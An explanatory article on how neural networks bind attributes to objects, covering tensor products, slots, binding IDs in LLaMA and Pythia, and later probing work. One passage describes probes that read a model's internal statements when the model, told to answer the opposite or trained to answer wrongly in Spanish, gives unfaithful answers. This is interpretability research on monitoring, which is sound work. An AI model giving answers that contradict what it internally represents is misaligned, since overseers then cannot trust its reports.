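# How neural networks bind attributes to objects, and whether property features are shared across objects

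## What is the binding problem in a neural network?

The binding problem is how a neural network can represent which attributes belong to which object, as well as which attributes and objects are present. For example, a picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A network that represents only which colours and shapes are present can't distinguish the two pictures. The same problem arises in text. A reader of "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Peru" has to associate Alice with France and Bob with Peru. Alice and Bob are the entities in that sentence and the countries are their attributes, just as the square in the first picture is an entity and red is its attribute.

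Psychologists and neuroscientists studied binding in people and brains for decades before anyone could look for it inside a language model. Most of the candidate solutions date from that time, and simple vector arithmetic is enough to compare them.

### Activations and how researchers study them

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, with each layer computing a new list from the previous one. A list of n numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in n-dimensional space. A property often corresponds to a direction in this space. For example, anything red in the input may shift the activations in one particular direction. Researchers call the representation of such a property a feature. Because vectors can be added together, one list of activations can contain several features at once.

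Current language models and many image encoders (networks that turn a picture into vectors) use the transformer design. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches in a picture. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Attention moves information between positions by having each position compute weights over other positions and take in a weighted sum of their information.

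A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to see whether a weighted sum of them can predict a property of the input, such as whether it contains red. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. The researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes. Steering also intervenes on activations, using concept vectors, which are directions that stand for a concept. The researcher adds a concept vector to the activations, removes it or swaps it for another, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

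### Why a plain sum loses the pairing

Let r and b be the vectors for red and blue, and s and c the vectors for square and circle. Suppose that a network represents an object as the sum of its features and a scene as the sum of its objects. Then:

- red square and blue circle: (r + s) + (b + c) = r + s + b + c
- blue square and red circle: (b + s) + (r + c) = r + s + b + c

The two vectors are identical. No probe or later layer, however large, can separate them, because a function gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. All four features can still be read from the vector, but the pairing is lost. Three objects that all differ in colour and shape have six possible pairings with the same sum, and four objects have 24. Two objects that share a colour cause no ambiguity. If each object has one colour and one shape, 2r + s + c can only be a red square and a red circle.

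Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the same failure with a red apple and a green pear. They call it the "superposition catastrophe", a term from the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg, and trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work on early neural networks. Real networks don't have to add things up in this way, but one that must fit a whole picture or sentence into a single fixed-size vector comes close to doing so, unless something in how it encodes the input prevents the loss.

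### Codes that keep the pairs

The simplest solution is a conjunctive code, which has a separate element for each combination of properties, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. Two scenes that differ only in which colour goes with which shape then activate different elements. However, this code needs many more elements. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 elements if each colour and each shape has its own, but 64 if each combination does. Adding eight sizes raises these numbers to 24 and 512.

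Conjunctive elements also don't help with pairs the network has not encountered. A network trained on red circles and blue squares does not gain an element for red squares. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015) gives the example of a system that has to report whether a shape is a square or a triangle and whether it is at the top or the bottom. If position has its own features, the system can report where a circle is without having encountered one before, but if every feature combines shape and position, it needs new features first.

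Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave conjunctive coding a general mathematical form. The tensor product r ⊗ s is a table of every entry of r multiplied by every entry of s, and the scene becomes r ⊗ s + b ⊗ c. In the simplest case, colours and shapes have separate sets of units, with red r = (1, 0), blue b = (0, 1), square s = (1, 0) and circle c = (0, 1). The red square and blue circle then give a table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the swapped scene, a red circle and a blue square, gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both tables have the same row and column totals (one red, one blue, one square, one circle), and the plain sum records only those totals.

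Multiplying the table by s gives the colour of the square as r(s·s) + b(c·s), where the dot product measures how far two vectors overlap. If s and c have length one and are at right angles, the result is exactly r. If they have length one but overlap, with c·s = 0.3, the result is r + 0.3b, which is mostly red with some blue. Smolensky called this unwanted addition "intrusion" and proved that it can be removed completely if the vectors in the role of s and c are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Multiplying the table by a vector that has a dot product of 1 with s and 0 with c, instead of by s, gives exactly r.

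Multiplication works on any two vectors, so a network that had it built in could represent a pair it had never been trained on, which separately learned elements can't do. The size problem remains, since eight by eight still gives 64 products. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) notes that the number grows exponentially when structures are nested. The choice of what to multiply also matters. Smolensky gives the example of two letter pairs, ab and cd, with each letter bound to its position and everything added together. The result has a and c as first letters and b and d as second letters, exactly as it would for ad and cb. Because both pairs use the same positions, the sum doesn't record which first letter goes with which second letter, so the original binding problem recurs at the level of pairs.

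A different approach is never to add the objects up in the first place. If one part of the network holds r + s and another part holds b + c, both can use the same colour and shape vectors without confusion. Greff and colleagues, in their 2020 survey, call such separate places slots, and point out that slots are the special case of a tensor product in which the second vector is just a slot number, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. What decides where an object goes varies:

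- Spatial slots belong to places in the image. Convolutional networks, the older standard design for vision, keep distant objects apart this way, but an object that moves may change slot, and objects that overlap are a difficulty.
- Category slots belong to kinds of object, and so cannot hold two objects of the same kind.
- Instance slots accept anything. Since they are all alike, they would all fill up with the same object unless some process takes the other slots into account.
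- Sequential slots hold one object per step of processing, which makes the number of objects flexible but means that later computation may not have access to all of them at once.

The survey counts self-attention models, which include transformers, among the networks with instance slots. For text, though, having a slot per token is not enough to bind attributes to objects. In "a red square and a blue circle", "red" and "square" are different tokens, so the network still needs a way to mark them as a pair. Attention could copy the colour to the position of "square", giving r + s there, or the network could use tags.

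Let t₁ and t₂ be tags, vectors with no meaning of their own. The four tokens become r + t₁, s + t₁, b + t₂ and c + t₂, and in the swapped scene the circle has t₁ and the square has t₂. To find the square's colour, one finds the token that contains s and then looks for a colour with the same tag. In a language model, such a tag is called a binding ID. Tagging requires few extra vectors, since colours and shapes keep their shared vectors and the network needs only as many tags as there are objects to keep apart at once.

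But the sum of the four tokens is r + s + b + c + 2t₁ + 2t₂ in both scenes, so added tags preserve the pairing only while the tokens stay separate. Averaging all the tokens into one vector for the whole picture loses the pairing, unless an earlier layer has already converted the tags into a form that survives averaging.

Objects can still be told apart after their vectors are added if each vector is first multiplied by its tag. Frady and colleagues describe a "protected sum", in which each object gets a random label whose entries are all +1 or −1, and the label multiplies the object's vector entry by entry before the addition. Multiplying the sum by the first label again cancels that label and returns r + s, plus something close to random noise from the other object. In general, tags preserve the binding only if moving the square from t₁ to t₂ changes the summed vector differently from moving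 the circle from t₁ to t₂. With added tags, both moves change the sum by t₂ − t₁, so when the shapes swap tags, the two changes have opposite signs and cancel.

### Where the problem comes from

Much of the case for treating binding as a separate problem comes from research on human vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole visual field at once, and that attention, moving from one location to the next, is the "glue" that joins the features at each location into an object. In one experiment, six people searched for a target on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, where the other letters were brown Ts and green Xs. When the target was a green T, which differed from the others only in its combination of colour and shape, search times rose linearly with the number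 of letters, consistent with a scan taking about 60 milliseconds per letter. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target.

They also predicted that features which attention has not joined may be joined wrongly. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes one of their experiments, in which four coloured shapes flashed up between two black digits. Participants had to report the digits first and then the features of one shape, which a cue picked out after the flash. They named features of the other three shapes more often than features that had not been shown, a difference that guessing alone would not produce. These errors are called illusory conjunctions, such as reporting a red A after looking at blue As and red Bs.

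Illusory conjunctions may reveal less about binding than they once seemed to. Henderson and McClelland argue that most published cases involve items so close together that they interfere with each other's perception, an effect called crowding, which needs no failure of attention. Some cases between distant items remain, but in the pair's own experiments these depended on whether the target letter lay just inside a digit that the participant was attending to, and hardly at all on where the other letter was. That fits badly with the idea that features recombine freely within a spotlight of attention. Even so, people did report a correct letter in a different letter's colour. *A world unglued* adds evidence from brain injury, describing patients with simultanagnosia, who have trouble seeing more than one object at a time and make many such errors.

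People may rarely notice how fragile binding is because they already know which features go together, such as green and grass. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) mentions this as one possible reason, and Treisman and Gelade had earlier observed that even an inattentive person is unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Similarly, an artificial network can get the colour of a banana right from general knowledge without binding anything, so a test of binding needs arbitrary pairs of objects and attributes, and ideally the swapped pairs too.

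In neuroscience, von der Malsburg (1981) objected in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* that conventional brain theory had no mechanism for expressing relations between active cells, such as the fact that two of them represent parts of one object. He proposed that correlations in the fine timing of the cells' signals express what belongs together. Greff and colleagues note two drawbacks of timing codes for artificial networks. Spiking signals do not fit the usual gradient-based training, and a single unit for red has trouble when two objects are red, because it would have to synchronize with both.

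In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn used this argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* against neural networks as models of the mind. They rejected the idea that a set of active features can represent a thought. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" with features for roles as well as people: John as agent, Mary as patient, loving, Bill as agent, Sally as patient, hating. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has exactly the same features. Richer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thought needs symbols with parts, and that a network could have these only by implementing a conventional symbol-processing machine.

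Smolensky began the work on tensor products as a reply to this attack. It succeeds on the narrow point by showing that vectors can represent structured pairs, with exact recovery, without a hand-made feature for each sentence. It leaves open whether a network would learn to use such a code through training.

Greff and colleagues were pessimistic on that question in 2020. They divide binding into forming objects out of raw input (segregation), keeping their features apart (representation) and using the objects in reasoning (composition). They argue that existing networks fail to generalise as people do because they cannot do these things flexibly. As evidence, they cite plain recurrent networks that were trained to remember several items at once and ended up using a separate unit for each item. Their diagnosis was about the networks of the time, and the way to check it on later ones is to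 examine their internals.

### Pairing and sharing are separate questions

Two easily confused questions need checking. The first is whether the network keeps track of which property belongs to which object, so that its activations differ in a way it can use between a scene and the same scene with the properties swapped. The second is whether the network represents a property the same way for all objects, so that the red of a square and the red of a circle are the same direction in activation space.

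The connection between them comes out if one writes the representation of a red square as r + s + i(r,s). The last part is the interaction term, whatever is left over once the general vectors for red and for square have done their share. In a single summed vector, the difference between the scene and its swap is then

i(r,s) + i(b,c) − i(r,c) − i(b,s).

All the other terms cancel. If red is fully shared across shapes, and the other properties are too, the interaction terms are zero and the scene and its swap have the same representation. At the other extreme, a network with unrelated directions for the red of squares and the red of circles has large interaction terms and no binding problem, since each colour vector already belongs to a shape. However, such a network must be larger and can't handle new combinations. Between these extremes, small interaction terms make the scene and its swap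 different but close together, and a little noise may be enough to confuse them. Sharing properties across objects therefore makes a code compact and lets it generalise, but also creates the need for a separate means of binding.

A network can share property features across objects and still keep track of which property belongs to which object. With separate slots or tagged tokens, it can represent red as the same direction for every object, because the slot's location or the token's tag records the pairing. The trade-off between sharing features and preserving pairings is strict only when the network adds everything into one sum.

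The two questions also need different experiments. To test binding, researchers can compare scenes with versions in which the objects' attributes are swapped, or measure how much information the activations hold about the pairing beyond what they hold about the features present. The natural test for sharing is a linear probe for red, but the training examples matter a great deal. A probe trained on both red squares and red circles can succeed even on a purely conjunctive code, by giving weight to the red-square element and to the red-circle element. Success is evidence that the two reds share a direction only if the probe detects red in circles without having been trained on any red circles.

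## How do language models mark which attribute goes with which entity?

Large language models mostly use tags to mark which attribute goes with which entity. When a model processes a text that pairs two people with two countries, its activations at each name and each country contain a vector for the word itself plus a tag, a vector that depends on which pair the word belongs to. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) identified these tags in the Pythia and LLaMA families of language models and named them binding IDs.

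Most of their experiments used short texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." The model then has to name the city Bob lives in. Its weights store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which it learned during training. But the information about where this Bob lives is only in the text, so the pairing of Bob with Thailand must be somewhere in the activations.

### The binding ID mechanism

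The mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt proposed has four steps:

1. The model gives each pair an ID according to its order in the text, whatever the words are. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1.
2. At the position of each name, the activations encode the name and its ID.
3. At the position of each country, the activations encode the country and its ID.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds Bob's ID, looks for the country with the same ID and uses that country to answer.

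In steps 2 and 3, the encoding is simple addition:

- Alice: f_E(Alice) + b_E(0)
- France: f_A(France) + b_A(0)
- Bob: f_E(Bob) + b_E(1)
- Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)

The f vectors represent the words and the b vectors are the tags. Each ID has two tag vectors, one for the entity and one for the attribute. The two can differ as long as the model can match b_E(1) with b_A(1). Each symbol covers the activations at its position in every layer.

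If Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, the sums for the two countries would change, but the total of all four sums would stay the same. Like any added tags, these preserve the pairing only because the model keeps the token positions separate.

### Testing it by changing the activations

On this account, the activations at "France" contain the country and ID 0, and nothing about Alice that matters for the answer. They should therefore be replaceable with activations from a text about someone else. Feng and Steinhardt tested this, which they call factorizability, on the LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Suppose a second text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. They copied the activations at "Italy" over those at "France" and kept the activations at all other positions as they were. Asked about Alice, the model now favoured the capital of Italy, and its answer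 about Bob stayed the same. When they copied Carol's activations over Alice's as well, the model gave Italy's capital for Carol. For Alice, whose name was no longer in the activations, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the answers. (Some of the information about a name turned out to be at the token after it, so they always replaced both.)

A model could also pass this test by using positions instead of tags, such as by choosing the country closest after the name. LLaMA and Pythia use rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position inside each attention layer rather than adding it to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore change a token's apparent position without changing its activations. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other in small steps until they had exchanged positions, then did the same with the two countries. If the model relied on position,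 either exchange should have reversed its answers. Exchanging the names made almost no difference, and exchanging the countries made a small one.

The small difference arose because a country became steadily more probable the later its apparent position, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding, which seems right, because a change that favours the same country for both people can't indicate which of them lives there. They correct for it in their accuracy measure by subtracting each answer's median score across questions before picking the highest-scoring answer.

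The result they call "position independence" shows only that moving the activations after the model has processed the text doesn't change the pairing. Order can still matter during processing, because the IDs follow the order of the pairs.

The most direct test was to exchange the IDs themselves, which requires information about their vectors. The individual vectors b_A(0) and b_A(1) cannot be isolated, because any constant vector could count as part of the ID or as part of the word, but their difference, Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0), can be estimated. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activations at the first country in one text from those at the second country in another. They averaged the result over 500 samples with varying names and countries, so that the parts for particular countries cancelled out and left the difference between the IDs. They estimated Δ_E(1) from the names in the same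 way.

Adding Δ_A(1) to the activations at "France" gives

f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(France) + b_A(1),

which is France with Bob's ID. Subtracting Δ_A(1) at "Thailand" gives Thailand Alice's ID. The model should then say that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the original text:

| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
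|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Names and countries | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Making both exchanges returned accuracy almost to its original level, as it should if Alice and France now share ID 1 and Bob and Thailand share ID 0. If each exchange had simply damaged the activations, making both should have lowered accuracy more than making one. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00 in every condition, so the directions of the vectors matter.

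The model can also use the exchanged pairs in further reasoning. In a harder task, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA reads that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. It is then told in the question that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when only the entities' or only the attributes' IDs were exchanged, and rose to 0.71 and 0.77 when both were.

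### What additivity implies about sharing

If the additive form is right, the attribute's own part is the same whichever entity the attribute belongs to. France has the vector f_A(France) whether Alice or Bob lives there. The two cases differ only by Δ_A(1), as do Alice's Thailand and Bob's Thailand, so there is no interaction term between the country and its ID. The patching experiment also shows this without assuming addition, since the activations for Carol's Italy worked unchanged for Alice.

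So in these tasks, LLaMA shares its attribute features across entities and still keeps track of the pairing.

However, these tests only show that any interaction terms are too small to change the model's answers. They also use arbitrary pairs, in which nothing about Alice affects what "France" means. Red hair and red wine are different colours, so a model might represent "red" differently in the two phrases even if it tags pairs purely by addition.

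### How general the tags are

The tags appear to form a continuous space rather than a fixed set of labels. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced the model to guessing. They then added a different vector to each pair, made from weighted combinations of the differences between tags measured in texts with three pairs. When the two added vectors were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. When they were far apart, accuracy was high, even for combinations with negative weights, which don't correspond to any measured tag. The model can therefore use tags it was not observed to produce, if they are different enough. In a long list, many tags may have to fit into the same space, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models also use other signals to look up bound entities.

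The IDs also transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the differences between IDs in texts with three people and three countries, then added differences estimated from another task. Guessing among the three countries would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the ID differences | Accuracy on people and countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| All names first, then all countries ("respectively") | 0.87 |
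| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| People and one-sentence biographies | 0.47 |
| No vector added | 0.30 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |

In the "respectively" version, the names and countries are not in separate sentences, so the tags can't simply mark which sentence a word is in. The low figure for biographies is less informative, because a biography covers many tokens and the method relies on the attribute being at one. In the coloured-shapes task, the question gives a colour and asks for the shape, so the model can use a tag to get from a property to an object as well as the other way round. Feng and Steinhardt also tried texts that link a name, a country and a hobby. They held one of the three fixed and swapped the IDs of the other two kinds of word, which reversed nearly all the answers, whichever item the question asked for.

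Larger models have clearer binding IDs. In both Pythia and LLaMA, the exchanges worked better in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they studied.

Feng and Steinhardt also found one task in which the model doesn't use IDs, a multiple-choice task about film reviews. The options came before the review, with "C: Negative" on one line and "A: Positive" on the next. LLaMA couldn't do the task, so they used Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. They patched in activations from a text in which the letters A and C were swapped. "Negative" is the first option in both texts, so it has the same content and the same ID, and copying its activations should change nothing if the model relies on IDs. But copying only the activations at the end of each option word and the space after it changed almost all the answers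 to those of the other text. Those activations must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this "direct binding", where attention copies one half of a pair to the position of the other. It is the main alternative to tags for a transformer, but with only one such task, it is hard to say how common it is.

### Reading statements out of a model

If a model's activations contain both the words and the tags, we should be able to work out which statements the model has taken from a text without asking it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a method for doing this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* and applied it to Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-following version of Llama 2. Each of their texts describes two people and gives each person's country, occupation and favourite food, six statements in all.

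The method first applies four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. At each token position, a probe compares the activation with one direction for each word in its vocabulary and outputs the best match, or nothing if every match is weak. The method then pairs each country, occupation or food with the name whose tag is most similar to its own, and outputs a statement such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

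The earlier differences are not enough for this second step, because they show how to turn Alice's tag into Bob's but not how Alice's tag relates to that of Laos. Feng and colleagues assumed that there is a matrix H for which b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) is large only when k and k′ are the same. To find it, they took a text with two pairs and moved both names' tags to their midpoint and both countries' tags to theirs, so that the model could only guess which name went with which country. They then considered adding a small vector x to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and doing the same to the countries with a vector y. If x and y match as tags, the model can distinguish the pairs again, and the probability of the right answers rises above one half. The second derivative (Hessian) of that probability with respect to x and y gives an estimate of H.

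H works like an attention score, multiplying entries of one vector by entries of another. Smolensky's tensor products use multiplication to create the stored pair, whereas here the model stores each pair by addition and uses multiplication only to match two tags.

The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, but the 50 strongest directions in H were enough to swap the pairings. Feng and colleagues computed H from texts with only two pairs, yet these directions also worked on a third. A subspace they found by gradient descent, also from texts with two pairs, could not swap the second and third.

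The next table shows the share of texts for which the probes got all six statements right, alongside the results of asking the model a series of questions. Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on the template sentences. GPT-3.5 rewrote those sentences as stories, then translated the stories into Spanish.

| Texts | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.97 | 1.00 |
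| Short stories | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Spanish translations | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Spanish, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Most of the errors on stories probably come from recognizing words rather than pairing them. The name probe got every name right in 99% of the stories, and the food, country and occupation probes got everything right in 85%, 92% and 88%. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in about 68% of the stories, and the pairing step would account for the drop from 68% to 55%. On a measure that gives partial credit for some correct statements, the probes scored 0.90 on stories, 0.78 on the Spanish texts, and 0.68 on the model that had learned to give wrong answers in Spanish.

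Feng and colleagues conclude that a model may represent a text faithfully even when its answers are unfaithful. This is not very surprising when the model is told to answer the opposite, because it has to work out the right answer first. In a more interesting test, of gender bias, they gave the model texts that stated the genders of people in stereotypically male and female occupations, sometimes against the stereotype. When asked about someone's gender, the model tended to follow the stereotype. The tags followed it much less often, but still sometimes did, so some of the bias affected the binding itself and not only the answers.

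The tags also seem to depend on both the meaning of the sentence and the order of mention. After "Alice and Bob are friends", some texts gave the country where "the latter" lives before the country where "the former" lives, so the countries came in the reverse order of the names. The probes got both pairs right in 44% of these texts. Independent random pairing would succeed in 25%, and pairing purely by order would succeed in none. In most of the failures, the method assigned both countries to the same person, and forbidding this raised accuracy to 76%. The similarity measure also did not reliably distinguish the second of three people from the third, even though exchanging their tags had worked.

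A single tag for each person can't distinguish two attributes of the same kind. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, tagging both cities as Sean's doesn't show which one he lives in. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters use two indices in such texts. One gives the order in which the text introduced the entity, and the other the order in which it introduced the relation, such as "comes from" or "lives in". Two to five directions in a middle layer were enough to predict both indices from the activations at the attribute. On a plot of the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation.

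The grid has causal effects too. When Dai and colleagues moved a city's activations around in the plane of the grid, the model's score for that city was highest in the cell it belonged to and fell off smoothly around it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. On the gender texts, the method identified the right person with an accuracy of 0.95 when the genders matched the stereotype and 0.94 when they didn't, better than the earlier probes.

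These indices depend partly on content. Attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", were close together in the grid. Dai and colleagues also fitted directions to texts on one subject and tested them on texts about another. The directions predicted the indices less well on the new subject until the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. This dependence on content may help explain why Feng and Steinhardt's ID vectors from coloured shapes worked less well than those from the original task.

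### When do networks learn to bind this way?

Nobody designs binding IDs into a language model, so they must develop in training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) looked for bindings in Pythia models at different points in training. At three model sizes (1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters), a linear probe on a middle layer read the bindings more accurately as training went on, rising above the one-in-six accuracy of guessing. The probe shows when the bindings become easy to read, but not when the model starts to use them.

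The kind of text a model is trained on also matters. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested how well models track the changing contents of a set of boxes. Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters did better after further training on large amounts of computer code, where variables often receive new values. The 7-billion-parameter model improved little. The tests measured the models' answers, so they don't show whether training on code strengthens the tags.

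In smaller networks, researchers can follow the whole process of learning to bind variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 38 million parameters on 17-line programs. A program might include the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, then ask for the value of z. For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the network began giving the number on the first or second line, a shortcut that often works because long chains of assignments tend to start early in the program. The network began to follow the chains after about 34,000 steps and eventually exceeded 99.9% accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that the final network still used the shortcut for some programs and overrode it where it would fail.

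If shortcuts come first, the training data may determine whether a network ever has to go beyond them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training networks from scratch. The main task was to continue a pattern of arbitrary tokens. To illustrate with words, the answer after "lamp dog lamp, chair fish" is "chair", because the first three words follow the rule ABA. After "lamp dog dog, chair fish", it is "fish", because the rule is ABB.

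To find out whether a network represents the rule separately from the words, they averaged its activations at the third token over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples. They then took a new ABA example, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average in every layer. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires. Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of IDs is the same kind of test, but it uses averages for positions in a list instead of averages for rules.

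Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy, and it depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

- **Vocabulary.** The flip rate was 0% with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more.
- **Rules.** With 100 tokens, it rose from 5% to 95% when the number of rules increased from two to ten. However, the ten rules were five-token patterns, so the sequences were longer as well as more varied.
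- **Role bias.** In some training sets, a share of the tokens appeared only in role A or only in role B. The flip rate fell from 98% with no such tokens to nearly 0% when all tokens were like this, although the networks remained accurate on data like those they had trained on.

Li and Webb also varied the number of training examples, from 200 to 200,000, but networks trained on few examples failed on new ones. A low flip rate in those networks only shows that they hadn't learned the task. The result on role bias is more informative, because the networks in that test solved the task by learning which tokens belonged to which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a small vocabulary and full bias failed, while those with a large vocabulary succeeded at every level of bias.

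A small vocabulary seems to delay the mechanism rather than prevent it. When training continued long after the networks had become accurate, the flip rate eventually rose sharply even with 50 or 100 tokens. With 50 tokens, the standard 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate. A tiny 2-layer network took longer to become accurate, but by then it already had the mechanism, with a flip rate of 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the tiny network lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

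The effect is not specific to transformers. Li and Webb removed several transformer features that might help with abstract rules, such as the separate projections that attention uses to compare and copy information, and the flip rate remained at about 90% or higher. They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention that receives all the tokens as one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its top accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

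Li and Webb then tested binding itself by giving the network two entity–attribute pairs followed by one of the two entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". As before, the real tokens were arbitrary, and the pairings changed with each sequence. They averaged the activations at the last token separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second, then swapped the two averages. They computed the averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half.

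With no role bias, this changed the answer to the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases. When every token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute, the rate fell to 44%. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary. Five tokens allow at most 800 different prompts, few enough for a network to memorize. The multilayer perceptron also reached 100%. In the transformer, patching showed that two attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) in the first layer identified which pair the question was about, and heads in later layers retrieved the attribute.

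This is weaker evidence for binding IDs than Feng and Steinhardt's. The first pair is always in the first two positions and the second pair in the next two, so a tag for the second pair and an instruction to look at the fourth position would produce the same flips. Li and Webb changed the activations at the question, not at the pairs, and didn't move tokens to separate the two explanations. The evidence is weakest for the multilayer perceptron, which has separate weights for each position and could easily learn to select a particular position. The experiment does show that these networks refer to a pair in a way that doesn't depend on the words in it.

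The result on role bias is also hard to apply to language models trained on ordinary text. In such text, people's names and countries mostly keep to their own roles, much as in the condition where the flip rate was 44%, yet exchanging IDs in LLaMA reversed nearly every answer. Something else about ordinary text must make up for this, perhaps the number of different relations it expresses or the many ways of phrasing them. Li and Webb varied the number of rules only in the pattern task, so their binding experiments don't show which of these matters.

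## How do language models look up a bound attribute when the text lists many?

When a text lists only two or three pairs, language models find a bound attribute mainly by its order in the list. When asked about Bob, for example, the model identifies that Bob is in the second pair and retrieves that pair's attribute. With twenty pairs, this method becomes unreliable in the middle of the list, and models also use the words themselves.

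### Retrieval by order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in activation space that represents order of mention. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on texts that put seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M...") and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned them, whatever their letters were.

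They then moved the activations for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the answer changed from coffee to stone after one step, to map after two, and to the seventh object after six. But three steps still gave "map", and the model never named the fourth object. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list, which they call an ordering ID, takes up a range along the direction rather than a single point.

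The direction mostly encodes order rather than the pairing. In texts rewritten so that no object was in any box, the order of the objects matched the order of the boxes almost as closely as in the originals.

A model can retrieve by order while ignoring token positions, so retrieval by order is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's "position independence". Feng and Steinhardt changed token positions, which count every token from the start of the text, whereas retrieval by order depends on a pair's place in the list. Putting "I will find out that" at the start of a text shifts every later token, but the second pair is still second. When Dai and colleagues added openings of various lengths, the values along their direction had almost no correlation with the length of the opening.

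The model's activations reflect the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) compared the activations at the end of questions about people like Carol with the average activations for questions about each place in a list. In Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models, the activations were closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place in 96% to 99% of cases.

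### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses the order in which items are mentioned to reach an answer. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

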